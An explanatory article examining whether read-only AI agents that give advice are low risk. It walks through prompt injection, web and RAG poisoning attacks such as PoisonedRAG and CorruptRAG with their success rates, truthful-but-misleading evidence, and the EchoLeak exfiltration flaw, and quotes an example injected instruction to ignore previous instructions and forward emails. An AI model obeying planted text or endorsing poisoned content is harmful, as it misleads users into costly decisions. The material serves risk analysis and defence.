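# Is Read-Only Access Low Risk for AI Agents That Advise People?

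## What read-only access means for an agent that gives advice

An AI agent is a language model that can use other software while it works on a task. Some agents can change things, such as by sending messages, placing orders or editing files. Others have read-only access, meaning they can search, open and retrieve information but cannot change any system. Schemes for rating the risk of agents commonly put these in the lowest tier. Many read-only agents are built to give advice. They gather information with their tools, recommend what a person should buy, take, sign or install, and leave any action to that person. However, much of what they read comes from people the user has never met, some of whom want the recommendation to come out a particular way. A rating based on what the agent can change does not account for these people's influence.

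### Agents, tools and permissions

The word "agent" long had no agreed meaning. The software developer Simon Willison now favours defining a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

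A tool is any outside service the model can use, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a search engine. The model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added as text to everything else the model is working from. A stranger's web page can therefore end up in the same stream of text as the user's question. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, acknowledges that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions that someone has embedded in a page.

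A write action, such as sending, buying, deleting or editing, changes something outside the agent. Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read a calendar but requires approval before it sends anyone an invitation. Under the Model Context Protocol, the supplier of a tool can label it read-only, meaning it does not modify its environment, and an application that trusts the supplier may then skip the confirmation box. A separate label, "open world", means the tool reaches outside entities, so its output may carry untrusted content. Web search is both read-only and open-world by these definitions, so an application that checks only the read-only label will run the search without asking for approval.

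Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that research agents mostly have read-only access to the web, and that their harms come mainly from what their reports contain. They add that recent products have begun to combine research with actions such as sending emails and filling in forms, so the same product may be read-only in one configuration and not in another.

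### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an advising agent which supplement to buy for better sleep. The model first turns the question into search queries, usually several. Google calls this query fan-out, and in its example a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to queries about herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. For the sleep question, the queries might be "best sleep supplements", "magnesium or melatonin for sleep" and "sleep supplement side effects". The documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool* estimates one to three searches for a single-fact question and ten or more for comparative research, and choosing a supplement is a comparison.

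The search engine's ranked list of results is the first text written by strangers that the agent reads. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes each result as having an address, a title, a snippet (the short description under the title) and, where available, the text of the page. According to Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide*, the snippet comes from the page's own content, and site owners have "complete control" over the words available for it. So the seller of a sleep supplement supplies the description that the agent may use to decide whether to open the seller's page. Sometimes the agent gets only the snippet. In the collection of real search results that Chen and colleagues built for their tests, about 30% of the ordinary results exposed only snippet-level content because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading.

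The agent then opens some of the pages. (OpenAI lists three actions for its search tool: search, open a page, and find text within a page.) Opening pages is the widest entry point. A page contains whatever its publisher wrote, and user-generated pages such as forum threads and wiki articles also contain whatever ordinary account holders have added.

After reading a page, the agent may search again. If a page about sleep aids mentions a compound or purity score that the user never asked about, the next query may well be about that compound or score. A stranger's text can therefore indirectly set the subject of the agent's own query. Luo and colleagues treat this feedback as a separate trust boundary because what the agent has already read determines what it looks for next.

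Last, the agent composes its recommendation. Chen and colleagues use the word "endorsement" for the step at which an agent turns retrieved content into its own claim or recommendation. In a small simulated experiment described in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) took the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin and added one sentence promoting Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist. The agent's report then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the thread. A reader could have followed that citation, but other influences are harder to trace because agents often consult more pages than they cite, as OpenAI notes of its own tool.

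After an early version of the paper by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov became public, a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognized that it was under attack and changed its moderation practices. The researchers then ran their simulation on 460 high-risk supplement questions adapted from related forums. Text planted on a single page could lead the agent to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

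### Stored collections, live search and deep research

An agent can also draw on a stored collection. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering a question by first fetching relevant texts from a collection and giving them to the model with the question. In a typical system a retriever converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that approximate their meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers lie closest to the question's. It usually does this once per question. A pharmacy chain might run a sleep-aid assistant this way over its own product leaflets. The chain knows what the collection holds and limits who can write to it. Retrieval poisoning, which is planting text where a system will fetch it so that its answers change as the planter wishes, then requires some way into the collection, as well as a passage that both matches the question and sways the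 answer. (Usage varies. Google also applies the term RAG to AI features that draw on its index of the public web.)

With live web search, anyone can publish pages the agent might read, and a search company's ranking determines what the agent sees. Developers can limit which sites the agent searches. OpenAI's search tool accepts a list of up to 100 permitted sites, and one example in its documentation, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows medical databases and health agencies but blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. An agent restricted like that is closer to the pharmacy's assistant than to an agent with open search, at least in terms of who can supply the text it reads.

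Deep-research agents split a question into sub-questions, run tens to hundreds of searches, and write a long report with citations. All this searching may not dilute the influence of a single bad page, because the same page can turn up in many searches. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that across 176 questions, user-generated pages made up 17–23% of the addresses that three open-source research agents retrieved, and a few of those pages came up repeatedly. One agent fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about product comparisons. Errors can also be harder to spot in a long report. Luo and colleagues point out that people are less likely to notice a false sub-conclusion when it sits among dozens of correct citations.

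### Instructions, false evidence and one-sided truth

Retrieved text can mislead an agent in different ways, and a system that resists one may still fall for another.

A prompt injection is an instruction to the model contained in material it retrieves. Anthropic describes an email with instructions for an agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. An agent without a tool for sending email cannot do this, but it can still follow a hidden line on a seller's page instructing AI systems to rank the seller's sleep supplement first.

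False evidence, such as an invented clinical trial or a fake customer review, gives the model something untrue to reason from without instructing it to do anything. Chen and colleagues compared this approach with direct commands by hiding a message in parts of a page that software reads and people do not see. One version worded the message as a command to the agent, and the other as a third-person statement of fact. Across 13 models, the average attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the system gives the answer the attacker chose) was 0.3% for the command and 2.4% for the statement. More than half of that 2.4% comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, on which the statement succeeded in 18.2% of cases and the command in 2.3%. The results are weak evidence that false facts generally work better than commands, but they do show that a model can reject a message worded as a command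 and accept it when it is worded as a fact.

The hardest case is evidence that is true but one-sided. Psychologists call misleading people with truthful statements paltering. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether it works on models. They selected and ordered truthful fragments from Twitter coverage of six news events to suggest rumours that no single fragment established. In one case they placed a count of 13 people next to reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and the agent concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of such rumours.

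*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents on factual questions, which are closer to shopping advice than news rumours are. The researchers added accurate documents that answered a similar-looking question with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 pairings of model and test, and by 17.3 points in the worst. In one pairing it rose, apparently because the agent used the extra facts as clues. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a seller could publish pages that closely match what shoppers ask but fail a condition the shopper set. For example, a page about sleep supplements might accurately report a trial in which magnesium helped people with a deficiency, which the user may not have.

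### Marketing in the same channel

Businesses had reasons to shape their pages long before agents read them. Search engine optimization (SEO) is shaping web content so that search engines rank it higher. Google itself teaches it, recommending clear writing, descriptive titles and up-to-date information. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is shaping web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it, whether honestly or not. The term comes from a paper first released in November 2023, whose best-known finding is a visibility gain of "up to 40%". According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, the researchers gave a model five documents, rewrote one of them, and found that the rewritten document's share of the answer, weighted by position, rose from 19.3% to 27.2%. Because the model was given the document both before and after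 the rewrite, the result doesn't show whether rewriting helps a page get retrieved.

Google plays down many of the supposed tricks for AI search, and Search Engine Journal quotes the company as saying that optimizing for it is "still SEO". Much of traditional SEO and AI search optimization is ordinary marketing. A supplement maker who puts the dose, price and laboratory results in plain text near the top of a page makes it easier for both models and shoppers to use. Competition also pushes honest sellers to optimize their pages, because one page's gain is another's loss. When researchers added references to a page in a 2023 study, the page ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the page ranked first lost 30.3%.

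People disagree about where marketing becomes manipulation. Google judges by purpose, and its spam policy prohibits mass-producing pages primarily to manipulate rankings or AI responses. Martinez proposes truthfulness, preserved meaning, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions as criteria. An outsider can check these more easily than a motive, but they allow content that is true but one-sided, such as a page published under a company's own name that reports only the favourable trials.

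### From planted text to a loss

For a stranger's text to hurt the person who asked about sleep, five things have to happen in order.

1. Planted: someone puts text where an agent may fetch it, say a forum comment praising a particular brand.
2. Retrieved: one of the agent's searches returns that text.
3. Endorsed: the agent recommends the brand as its own advice.
4. Acted on: the user buys the brand, and would not have done so otherwise.
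5. Costly: the purchase leaves the user worse off, through wasted money, a clash with a prescribed medicine or a delayed visit to a doctor.

Influence harm is the name for what lies at the end: loss to a person, or damage to their ability to reason, caused by advice that someone has steered. Since each step presupposes the one before, the chance that a given piece of planted text leads to a loss on a given request is a product:

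P(loss) = P(retrieved) × P(endorsed | retrieved) × P(acted on | endorsed) × P(costly | acted on)

The vertical bar means "given that". The product can be no larger than its smallest factor. If one user in ten acts on a steered recommendation, at most one such recommendation in ten can lead to a loss, no matter how easy the agent is to steer.

Published attack success rates usually cover only part of this product. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume that the search engine returns the attacker's page and measure what the agent does next. Martinez finds the same imbalance across the literature, with strong evidence that a retrieved document can alter an answer, much less on whether a page gets retrieved in ordinary use, and almost none on lasting changes in what people buy. An attack success rate of 30% therefore does not mean that 30% of users come to harm. The formula also describes only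 one request, whereas a single comment on a popular thread can reach the agents of many people who ask related questions.

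## Why reading is rated safer than writing, and where the reasoning fails

Most organizations that publish risk tiers for agents rate reading as safer than writing. Their reasons suit an agent that manages files or servers. For an agent that advises people, those reasons hold only if the user catches bad advice and can undo whatever they do because of it.

### What the published tiers measure

Stanford University IT's *Know Your Risks* requires the university's staff to place every AI system in a low, moderate or high risk tier before deploying it. A low-risk system, among other things, "can only perform read-only actions: search, retrieve, summarize, cite" and is "easily reversible". Stanford also considers a system's "influence on decisions", and it lists medical diagnosis aids and financial aid decision-making as high risk. A diagnosis aid may only read a patient's record and suggest what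 is wrong, so Stanford's own examples imply that a read-only system can be dangerous. But the written criteria for the high tier don't explain why. They cover sensitive data, autonomy and irreversible actions, and a diagnosis aid presumably qualifies because it handles patient data. An agent that uses public web pages to advise a staff member on sleep supplements would fit the low tier.

Microsoft makes a similar ranking in *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for developers who run coding agents on GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code. The unit says read-only actions "can be allowed by default". The lowest of its four levels of autonomy lets an agent "inspect, summarize, classify, and recommend changes", which puts recommending in the same group as reading. That is sensible for code because a recommended change can still be tested and reviewed by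 a colleague before it affects anyone, whereas a recommendation to take a supplement usually goes through no such checks.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also groups advice with reading. The lowest of the four levels in its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* is "No Agency", for agents that "provide information and recommendations" but need a person to make any change. Elsewhere AWS describes this level as "read-only or advisory mode". Its example is an agent that searches calendars and suggests a meeting time. If the suggestion is bad, someone has to reschedule a meeting.

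Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, objects to the name "No Agency". Read-only agents choose their own queries and sources and decide what is relevant, which Huang considers a form of agency. The article proposes a score instead:

risk score = data operation (read-only 1, write-only 2, read and write 3) × level of agency (low 1, medium 2, high 3)

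No read-only agent can score above 3 out of 9. Huang describes an agent that watches a company's transactions for fraud around the clock but can only flag them. Huang calls it "inherently lower risk despite high autonomy" and contrasts it with an agent that can write but needs approval for each change. Yet the formula scores the fraud agent higher, at 1 × 3 = 3, than the writing agent, at 2 × 1 = 2. Huang also lists five main risks of read-only agents. All five concern what happens to data, such as leaks and privacy violations, and none is bad advice. A separate list of factors to consider includes the "business impact of agent errors", but the score leaves it out.

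OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends rating the risk of each tool, rather than each agent, based on "read-only vs. write access, reversibility, required account permissions, and financial impact". A web search tool looks low-risk on all of these, and because the rating applies to the tool, it stays the same whether the user asks about kettles or pension funds.

Anthropic's guide for security chiefs, *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), considers the content an agent takes in before its permissions. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, asks four questions about any proposed agent. The first is "What untrusted content does it ingest?", where untrusted content is anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, including the open web. If the answer is "nothing", then "the agent-specific risk is near zero". The second question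 is about permissions, and Clinton remarks that "Read-only is a different concern from read/write". This order suits advising agents better, because an agent with open web search raises a concern before anyone looks at its permissions. The third question is how far damage could spread, and Clinton sorts outcomes into "an anomaly, an annoyance, a data exposure, or a true incident". A user taking the wrong medicine on an agent's advice does not clearly fit any of these categories.

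Government guidance comes closest to covering advice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber agencies from five countries recommend classifying an agent's actions by "potential impact, likelihood and reversibility". They also say that agents should "consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions" and that a person should approve "high impact actions or outputs" in advance. A recommendation is an output, but the agencies' examples of what needs approval are system resets, outgoing network traffic and record deletions.

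### The case for the lower rating

Suppose one version of the sleep-supplement agent only recommends a product, and another also buys it with a shopping tool. A planted forum comment fools both. The first user can still find the recommendation odd and ignore it, but the other agent has already spent the second user's money. In the formula for P(loss), P(acted on | endorsed) is therefore close to 1 for the buying agent and lower for the advising one. Everything else being equal, removing the shopping tool cannot make a loss more likely.

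Limiting an agent's permissions also works when the agent is easy to fool. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss well-developed attacks, and it advises designing systems so that a successful attack can do little. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker whose employer expects some customers to lie and so caps the refunds the worker can give. Read-only access is a very strict limit of this kind. A fooled agent that can only read cannot delete a database, and the operator has no altered files to restore after an attack.

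Rating reading as risky would also cause problems. Nobody could usefully approve every search that a research agent runs for one report. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that frequent alerts "can train people to click through prompts without thinking". Clinton adds that when security teams refuse requests for agents, employees connect the agents anyway, where nobody can monitor them.

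These are good reasons to withhold write access from an agent that does not need it. But they only show that an agent is safer without write access than the same agent with it, not that every read-only agent is safer than every agent that can write. Microsoft rates edits to documentation as low risk and suitable for full automation, because a bad edit is easy to reverse. An agent that corrects typos in a software manual is clearly less dangerous than a read-only agent that tells someone with a heart condition which supplement to take.

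### Applying the same reasons to advice

The claim that a user can discard a bad answer assumes that the user can recognize one. Someone who asks which supplement to take usually asks because they don't know. They see a finished recommendation, while the planted comment is in one of the pages the agent read. OpenAI says that for a filter inspecting incoming text, spotting a developed attack becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation". The user faces the same problem and has usually seen less of the text than the filter.

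Users know some things the agent may not, such as what other medicines they take. Some advice is also easy to check. For example, a user can see that a suggested meeting time clashes with a dentist's appointment. So users can catch bad advice, but how reliably they do so depends on the question and on whether they check in practice.

Advice is also harder for users to check than an action they are asked to approve. When an agent asks permission to send an invitation to Anna, the user already knows whom they meant to invite and can spot a wrong name. A user who asks what to buy has no answer in mind to compare with the agent's. The recommendation helps form the intention that the user would normally check an action against.

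The second reason, that nothing has changed, is true of the computer systems. Published tiers depend on whether the agent's own action is reversible, and a search always is, but the user's next action may not be. For example, an agent asked for a supplier's current bank details might return those on a fraudster's page, and the user who then pays the invoice may never recover the money. Someone who delays treatment because of bad advice cannot get the lost months back. OpenAI lists making payments among the high-risk actions that need human oversight when an agent performs them, but that rating doesn't cover the same payment when the agent only tells the user where to send the money.

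Clinton recommends human review of "any destructive or one-way decision" when an agent draws on untrusted sources. When an agent advises someone, the reviewer is also the person being misled, and the agent may be their main source of information. A second person could help, such as a pharmacist or a colleague who phones the supplier on a known number. People usually rate read-only access as low risk without assuming any such check.

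The third reason is that the damage a read-only agent can do is supposedly limited. OpenAI analyses attacks by looking for a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool). An agent that only searches and answers has an obvious source but few of these sinks, so it looks safe. But the user is also a sink. How much a user can lose by following the agent's advice depends on what they asked about and what they have the power to do, not on the agent's permissions.

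### Two older models of reading and writing

Researchers working on military computers in the 1970s studied the dangers of reading and writing separately, and reached opposite answers depending on what they wanted to protect. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a line of work on secrecy. The model that bears their names gives a secrecy level to each subject, such as a running program, and to each object, such as a file. It has two rules:

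- A subject may read an object only if secrecy(object) ≤ secrecy(subject).
- A subject may write to an object only if secrecy(subject) ≤ secrecy(object).

The first rule stops a program with low clearance from opening a secret file. The second stops a program with high clearance from copying what it has read into a public file. A highly cleared program may therefore read public material freely, and the danger comes from what it writes.

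Ken Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) addresses whether information is sound, and gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs can safely read it, but military logistics depend on it in an emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. A single secrecy level cannot both allow wide reading and restrict changes.

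Biba also distinguished direct sabotage from indirect sabotage, comparing the first to a knife attack and the second to poisoned food. In a computer, direct sabotage means overwriting a program's data, and indirect sabotage means supplying bad data for the program to use. Planted text is indirect sabotage because the agent fetches it itself.

Biba proposed three policies. Young, in *Foundations of Computer Security*, a set of university lectures, notes that only one, strict integrity, had much lasting influence. It gives every subject and object an integrity level, meaning roughly how far others can trust it, and reverses the two secrecy rules:

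- A subject may read an object only if integrity(subject) ≤ integrity(object).
- A subject may write to an object only if integrity(object) ≤ integrity(subject).

Together, the rules stop untrusted text from reaching a trusted document, even through a chain of programs. Suppose a program reads a source and writes a summary. The write rule requires integrity(summary) ≤ integrity(program), and the read rule requires integrity(program) ≤ integrity(source), so integrity(summary) ≤ integrity(source). The same holds for each further program in the chain, so the final document cannot have a higher integrity level than the original source.

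The two models conflict when applied to a single agent. Suppose a pharmacy chain gives its AI assistant a high secrecy level because it can see customers' prescriptions, and a high integrity level because staff rely on its advice. A public forum thread about sleep aids has low levels of both.

| What the assistant does | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba's strict integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the forum thread | Allowed | Forbidden |
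| Posts in the forum thread | Forbidden | Allowed |

Posting could reveal someone's prescriptions, and reading could bring a stranger's false claim into trusted advice. If the chain makes the assistant read-only, the assistant complies with the secrecy rules because it can no longer post, but it still breaks Biba's read rule every time it opens the thread.

Like Biba's write rule, today's risk tiers are meant to stop an unreliable agent from changing something important, but most of them leave his read rule out of the rating. Ray (2018), in lecture notes on computer security, points out that the secrecy and integrity models impose conflicting constraints when they share one label, and recommends independent labels. A single tier based on write access has a similar weakness, because it cannot show that an agent is safe under one rule and exposed under the other.

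Strict integrity would be costly for an advising agent. The pharmacy's assistant could read official leaflets but no forum, and a highly trusted shopping agent could hardly use the open web at all. Biba acknowledged that the policy makes many objects unreadable and described two alternatives. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its own integrity level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read:

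new integrity(subject) = min(integrity(subject), integrity(object))

After opening the forum thread, the assistant would be trusted no more than the forum and could no longer write to the pharmacy's trusted records. Biba found this awkward because a program can lock itself out of its own work and recover only by restarting.

The other alternative, the ring policy, lets a program read anything and makes the program responsible for checking what it reads. Agents with open web search work much like this. Biba's version relied on verifying that the program checked properly, which nobody can yet do for a language model. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends something nearer to strict integrity, telling developers to design workflows "so untrusted data never directly drives agent behavior". One method is to extract only fixed fields from outside text. An agent could get a supplement's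 price this way, but it would have more trouble with customer reviews, where the free text is the evidence.

Biba's rules also have limits that matter for advice. They preserve whatever trust levels someone has assigned, so a wrong label leads to a wrong result, as when a trusted official page is out of date or an untrusted forum comment is correct. Bad information can also come from the program itself. Purdue University's *Access Control* lectures note that a subject must read a secret before leaking it, but "can introduce low-integrity information without reading any". A language model does this when it invents a dosage, even if it has read only official leaflets.

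### Read requests that send data out

An agent with read-only access can still send information out. To open a web page, it has to send the page's address to a server, and the server's owner can usually see that address in a log. The address can include extra text, so an attacker can plant instructions that lead the agent to request an address with the user's private details attached, then collect the details from the log.

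*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work documents and email. An outsider could have extracted private data by sending the user an email, even if the user clicked nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the details became public, and analysts found no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, blames a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

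Developers can reduce this risk without making the agent's advice more reliable. OpenAI lets its agents load a web address automatically only if an independent web index has already recorded it, because a public address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. OpenAI says this check does not guarantee that "the content of a web page is trustworthy".

### Read-only roles that grow

A rating also goes out of date when an agent gains new abilities. Microsoft's security blog describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first task only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more access than it needs. Microsoft calls this growth "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited". Read access can accumulate too. Access to email, files, support tickets or code may look low-risk on its own, but an agent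 with all four can piece together information that no single system reveals.

Sometimes an agent's access grows on a planned schedule, as in Huang's example, where the agent is read-only for its first year and gains write access after month 12. Stanford University IT tells staff to update a system's classification as its capabilities change, and staff who do so would reclassify the agent at that point. Smaller additions are easier to overlook. An assistant that starts saving notes to its own memory, for example, has gained a kind of write access even if it changes no outside system.

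An agent can also become able to do more without any new permissions. Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to help with technical incidents. It could read system logs, post in the chat service Slack and draft documents, but not edit code. In November 2025 the company replaced the underlying model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before the responsible person had arrived. It then asked another agent on Slack, one that could write code, for a fix. The second agent wrote the fix, and a person reviewed it before it went live.

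## Poisoning a document collection that an assistant searches

Read-only access limits what an assistant can change, but other people may still be able to change the documents it reads. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in stored collections, such as the product leaflets that a pharmacy chain's assistant searches. In their tests, an attacker could determine the answer to a chosen question by planting a few texts, and sometimes only one. In a real company, the attack's success would depend partly on what the attacker needs to know, but mostly on whether the attacker can get a text into the collection.

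### How the search chooses what to read

The lists of numbers that a retriever uses to represent questions and stored texts are called embeddings. The retriever scores each stored text by how similar its embedding is to the question's:

score(question, text) = similarity(embedding(question), embedding(text))

A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Real lists have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about melatonin becomes (0.9, 0.1), a leaflet on melatonin becomes (0.8, 0.3) and a leaflet on sunscreen becomes (0.1, 0.9). The melatonin leaflet scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the sunscreen leaflet scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The retriever passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model, where k is often between three and ten.

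The score reflects how closely a text resembles the question. It doesn't depend on whether the text is true or who wrote it.

### The attacker's problem

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, described the attack as an optimization problem. The attacker picks M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a wrong answer Rᵢ for each. D is the existing collection, Γ is the set of planted texts, and E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts that the retriever returns from the two combined. The attacker wants the Γ that does best on this measure:

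maximize over Γ: (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the successes, and dividing it by M, the number of target questions, gives the attack success rate.

Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears in the model's reply. When they checked replies by hand, they got similar success rates, such as 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4. Counting every reply that contains the answer could overstate success against a more careful model, because a reply that mentions a false claim to reject it also counts.

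They derive two conditions that a planted text has to meet:

- Retrieval condition: the text must score high enough to be among the k texts that the model reads.
- Generation condition: the model must give the attacker's answer after reading the text. Zou and colleagues test this by giving the model the planted text on its own.

The two can conflict because a text can closely resemble a question without answering it. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, texts that just repeated the question took all k places but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Passages that only supported the false answer took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. When Zou and colleagues combined a part that matched the question with a part that supported the false answer, the texts took 96% of the places and succeeded for 97% of the questions.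 But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the false passages succeeded every time without a part that matched the question.

The generation condition is also stricter than it needs to be. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) describes a planted passage that works only in combination with genuine evidence. For example, a planted note might falsely claim that a new sleep aid has the same active ingredient as an old one. A genuine leaflet saying that the old one is safe with blood-pressure tablets would then lead the assistant to say that the new one is safe with them too. Someone who checked whether the note alone produced bad advice could easily miss the attack.

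### What the 97% result assumed

The 97% figure comes from tests in which the attacker could not see the collection, the retriever or the model. Zou and colleagues targeted 100 questions and planted five texts for each among 2,681,468 clean ones. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with both Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4, and at least 88% of the time with each of the eight models they tried.

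This result is less surprising than the size of the collection suggests, because the retriever passed on only five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually read nothing but planted text. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts instead, so that about 10% were planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. An agent that could search several times before answering gave the attacker's answer to 52–72% of questions, depending on the question set.

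The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question and could add documents freely, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. The questions had short factual answers, such as the release date of an iPhone. A request for advice such as "Which sleep aid should I take?" has no single correct answer, and people phrase it in many ways.

Zou and colleagues also asked the poisoned system 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and the planted texts changed none of the answers. This may matter more to a company than the 97%, because someone who tested an assistant with a sample of ordinary questions would probably notice nothing wrong.

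### One planted text instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that real attackers can rarely outnumber the genuine evidence. They examined 50 ordinary questions and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer, so five planted texts would easily outnumber them. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one planted text per question, its success rate on Natural Questions fell to between 52% and 69%, depending on the model.

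They then designed an attack, CorruptRAG, that needs only one text. The text calls the correct answer outdated and presents the attacker's answer as the latest information. This can lead a model to disregard all four genuine texts retrieved with it. The attacker has to know the correct answer as well as the question, but the answer is usually easy to find. One version of CorruptRAG succeeded for 89% of the questions with GPT-4o and 97% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Retrieving 30 texts instead of five made little difference.

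Companies can't simply tell a model to distrust such claims, because newer information is usually better. An assistant that ignored every notice of a policy change would soon give staff wrong answers about leave and expenses.

How the system handles conflicting texts also makes a large difference. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) planted one CorruptRAG text for each of 921 questions and ran the same model, GPT-5-mini, in four system designs. A simple design, which reads ten texts and answers, gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. The rate was 24.4% for a design in which the model uses code to search and compare a larger body of text on the topic. Both designs answered about 92% of questions correctly before the attack. Korn also tried a debate between ten copies of the model, each holding one text, but that system failed to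 answer 41.4% of the questions even with no planted text.

Korn compared CorruptRAG with plain passages that contradicted the correct answer without calling it outdated. In three of the four designs, most of CorruptRAG's advantage came from its arguments against the other sources, and less came from being easier to retrieve.

### Split documents, reworded questions and unfamiliar collections

Real systems usually cut documents into chunks and retrieve each chunk separately. A cut can separate the part of a planted text that matches the question from the part that supports the false answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that earlier attacks weaken severely under these conditions. With 128-token chunks (roughly 100 words) and the model Llama3-8b, the best of four earlier attacks succeeded for 54% of questions about Harry Potter. Rewording the questions reduced the earlier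 attacks' success by a further 40–50%.

However, an attacker can plan for chunking. Hu, Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model to write texts that still work after they are split, or when the user words the question differently. This attack succeeded for 88% of the same questions, and rewording them reduced its success rate by only 7%. Chunking is therefore not a dependable barrier, although earlier studies did overstate how well their attacks would work in real systems.

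The researchers also tried controversial questions, which are closer than trivia to requests for advice. With the model Qwen3-8b, the share of answers with a negative tone rose from 6% to 60%. Two earlier attacks designed to sway opinions reached 10% at most. These figures measure only tone, as judged by a program, so they are evidence that planted text can slant a discussion, but not that it can make a model recommend a particular product.

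Attackers may not need to guess much of a question's wording either. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents per question in a collection of scientific texts. When they included only two randomly chosen words from a long question, about a fifth of its meaningful words, at least one planted document reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time. With four words, this rose to 89.5%. The researchers measured only retrieval, so a model might still have ignored the documents.

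Some planted texts work only in the collection they were made for. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested this on 156,777 documents from a network security company. The retriever returned none of the texts tuned for other collections, while new texts tuned with the system's own embedding model all ranked first or second. These results come from only three scenarios. The texts tuned for other collections had also been tuned to a different embedding model, so it is unclear whether the documents or the model made the difference.

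Thornton's 0% also does not apply to every kind of planted text. Zou and colleagues reached 95–97% on Natural Questions with three different retrievers, without knowledge of them, because their texts matched the wording of the question. Even when an attacker needs the right embedding model, that is not much of an obstacle, since many systems use a publicly available one.

### When attackers compete

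Most of these studies assume a single attacker per question. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when several attackers target the same question, each with a different wrong answer. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 73.8% when it was the only attack to 7.6% when it competed with others. The success rate of GASLITE, the strongest of the seven attacks tested, fell from 87.2% to 57.7%.

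They ranked the attacks with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength from contests between pairs. It gives each attack a strength θ:

P(A beats B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

GASLITE's strength was 1.69 and PoisonedRAG's was −0.23, so the formula predicts that GASLITE would win about 87% of contests between them. It also predicts that the AdvDecoding attack, with a strength of −0.14, would beat PoisonedRAG 52% of the time, even though AdvDecoding succeeded only 49% of the time when it had no rivals. A high success rate without rivals is therefore a poor guide to which attack would win when several target the same question.

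Competition between attackers may not help the person asking. If PoisonedRAG fails because another attack succeeds, the answer is still false. The 7.6% is the chance that one particular attacker succeeds, which can be much lower than the chance of a wrong answer.

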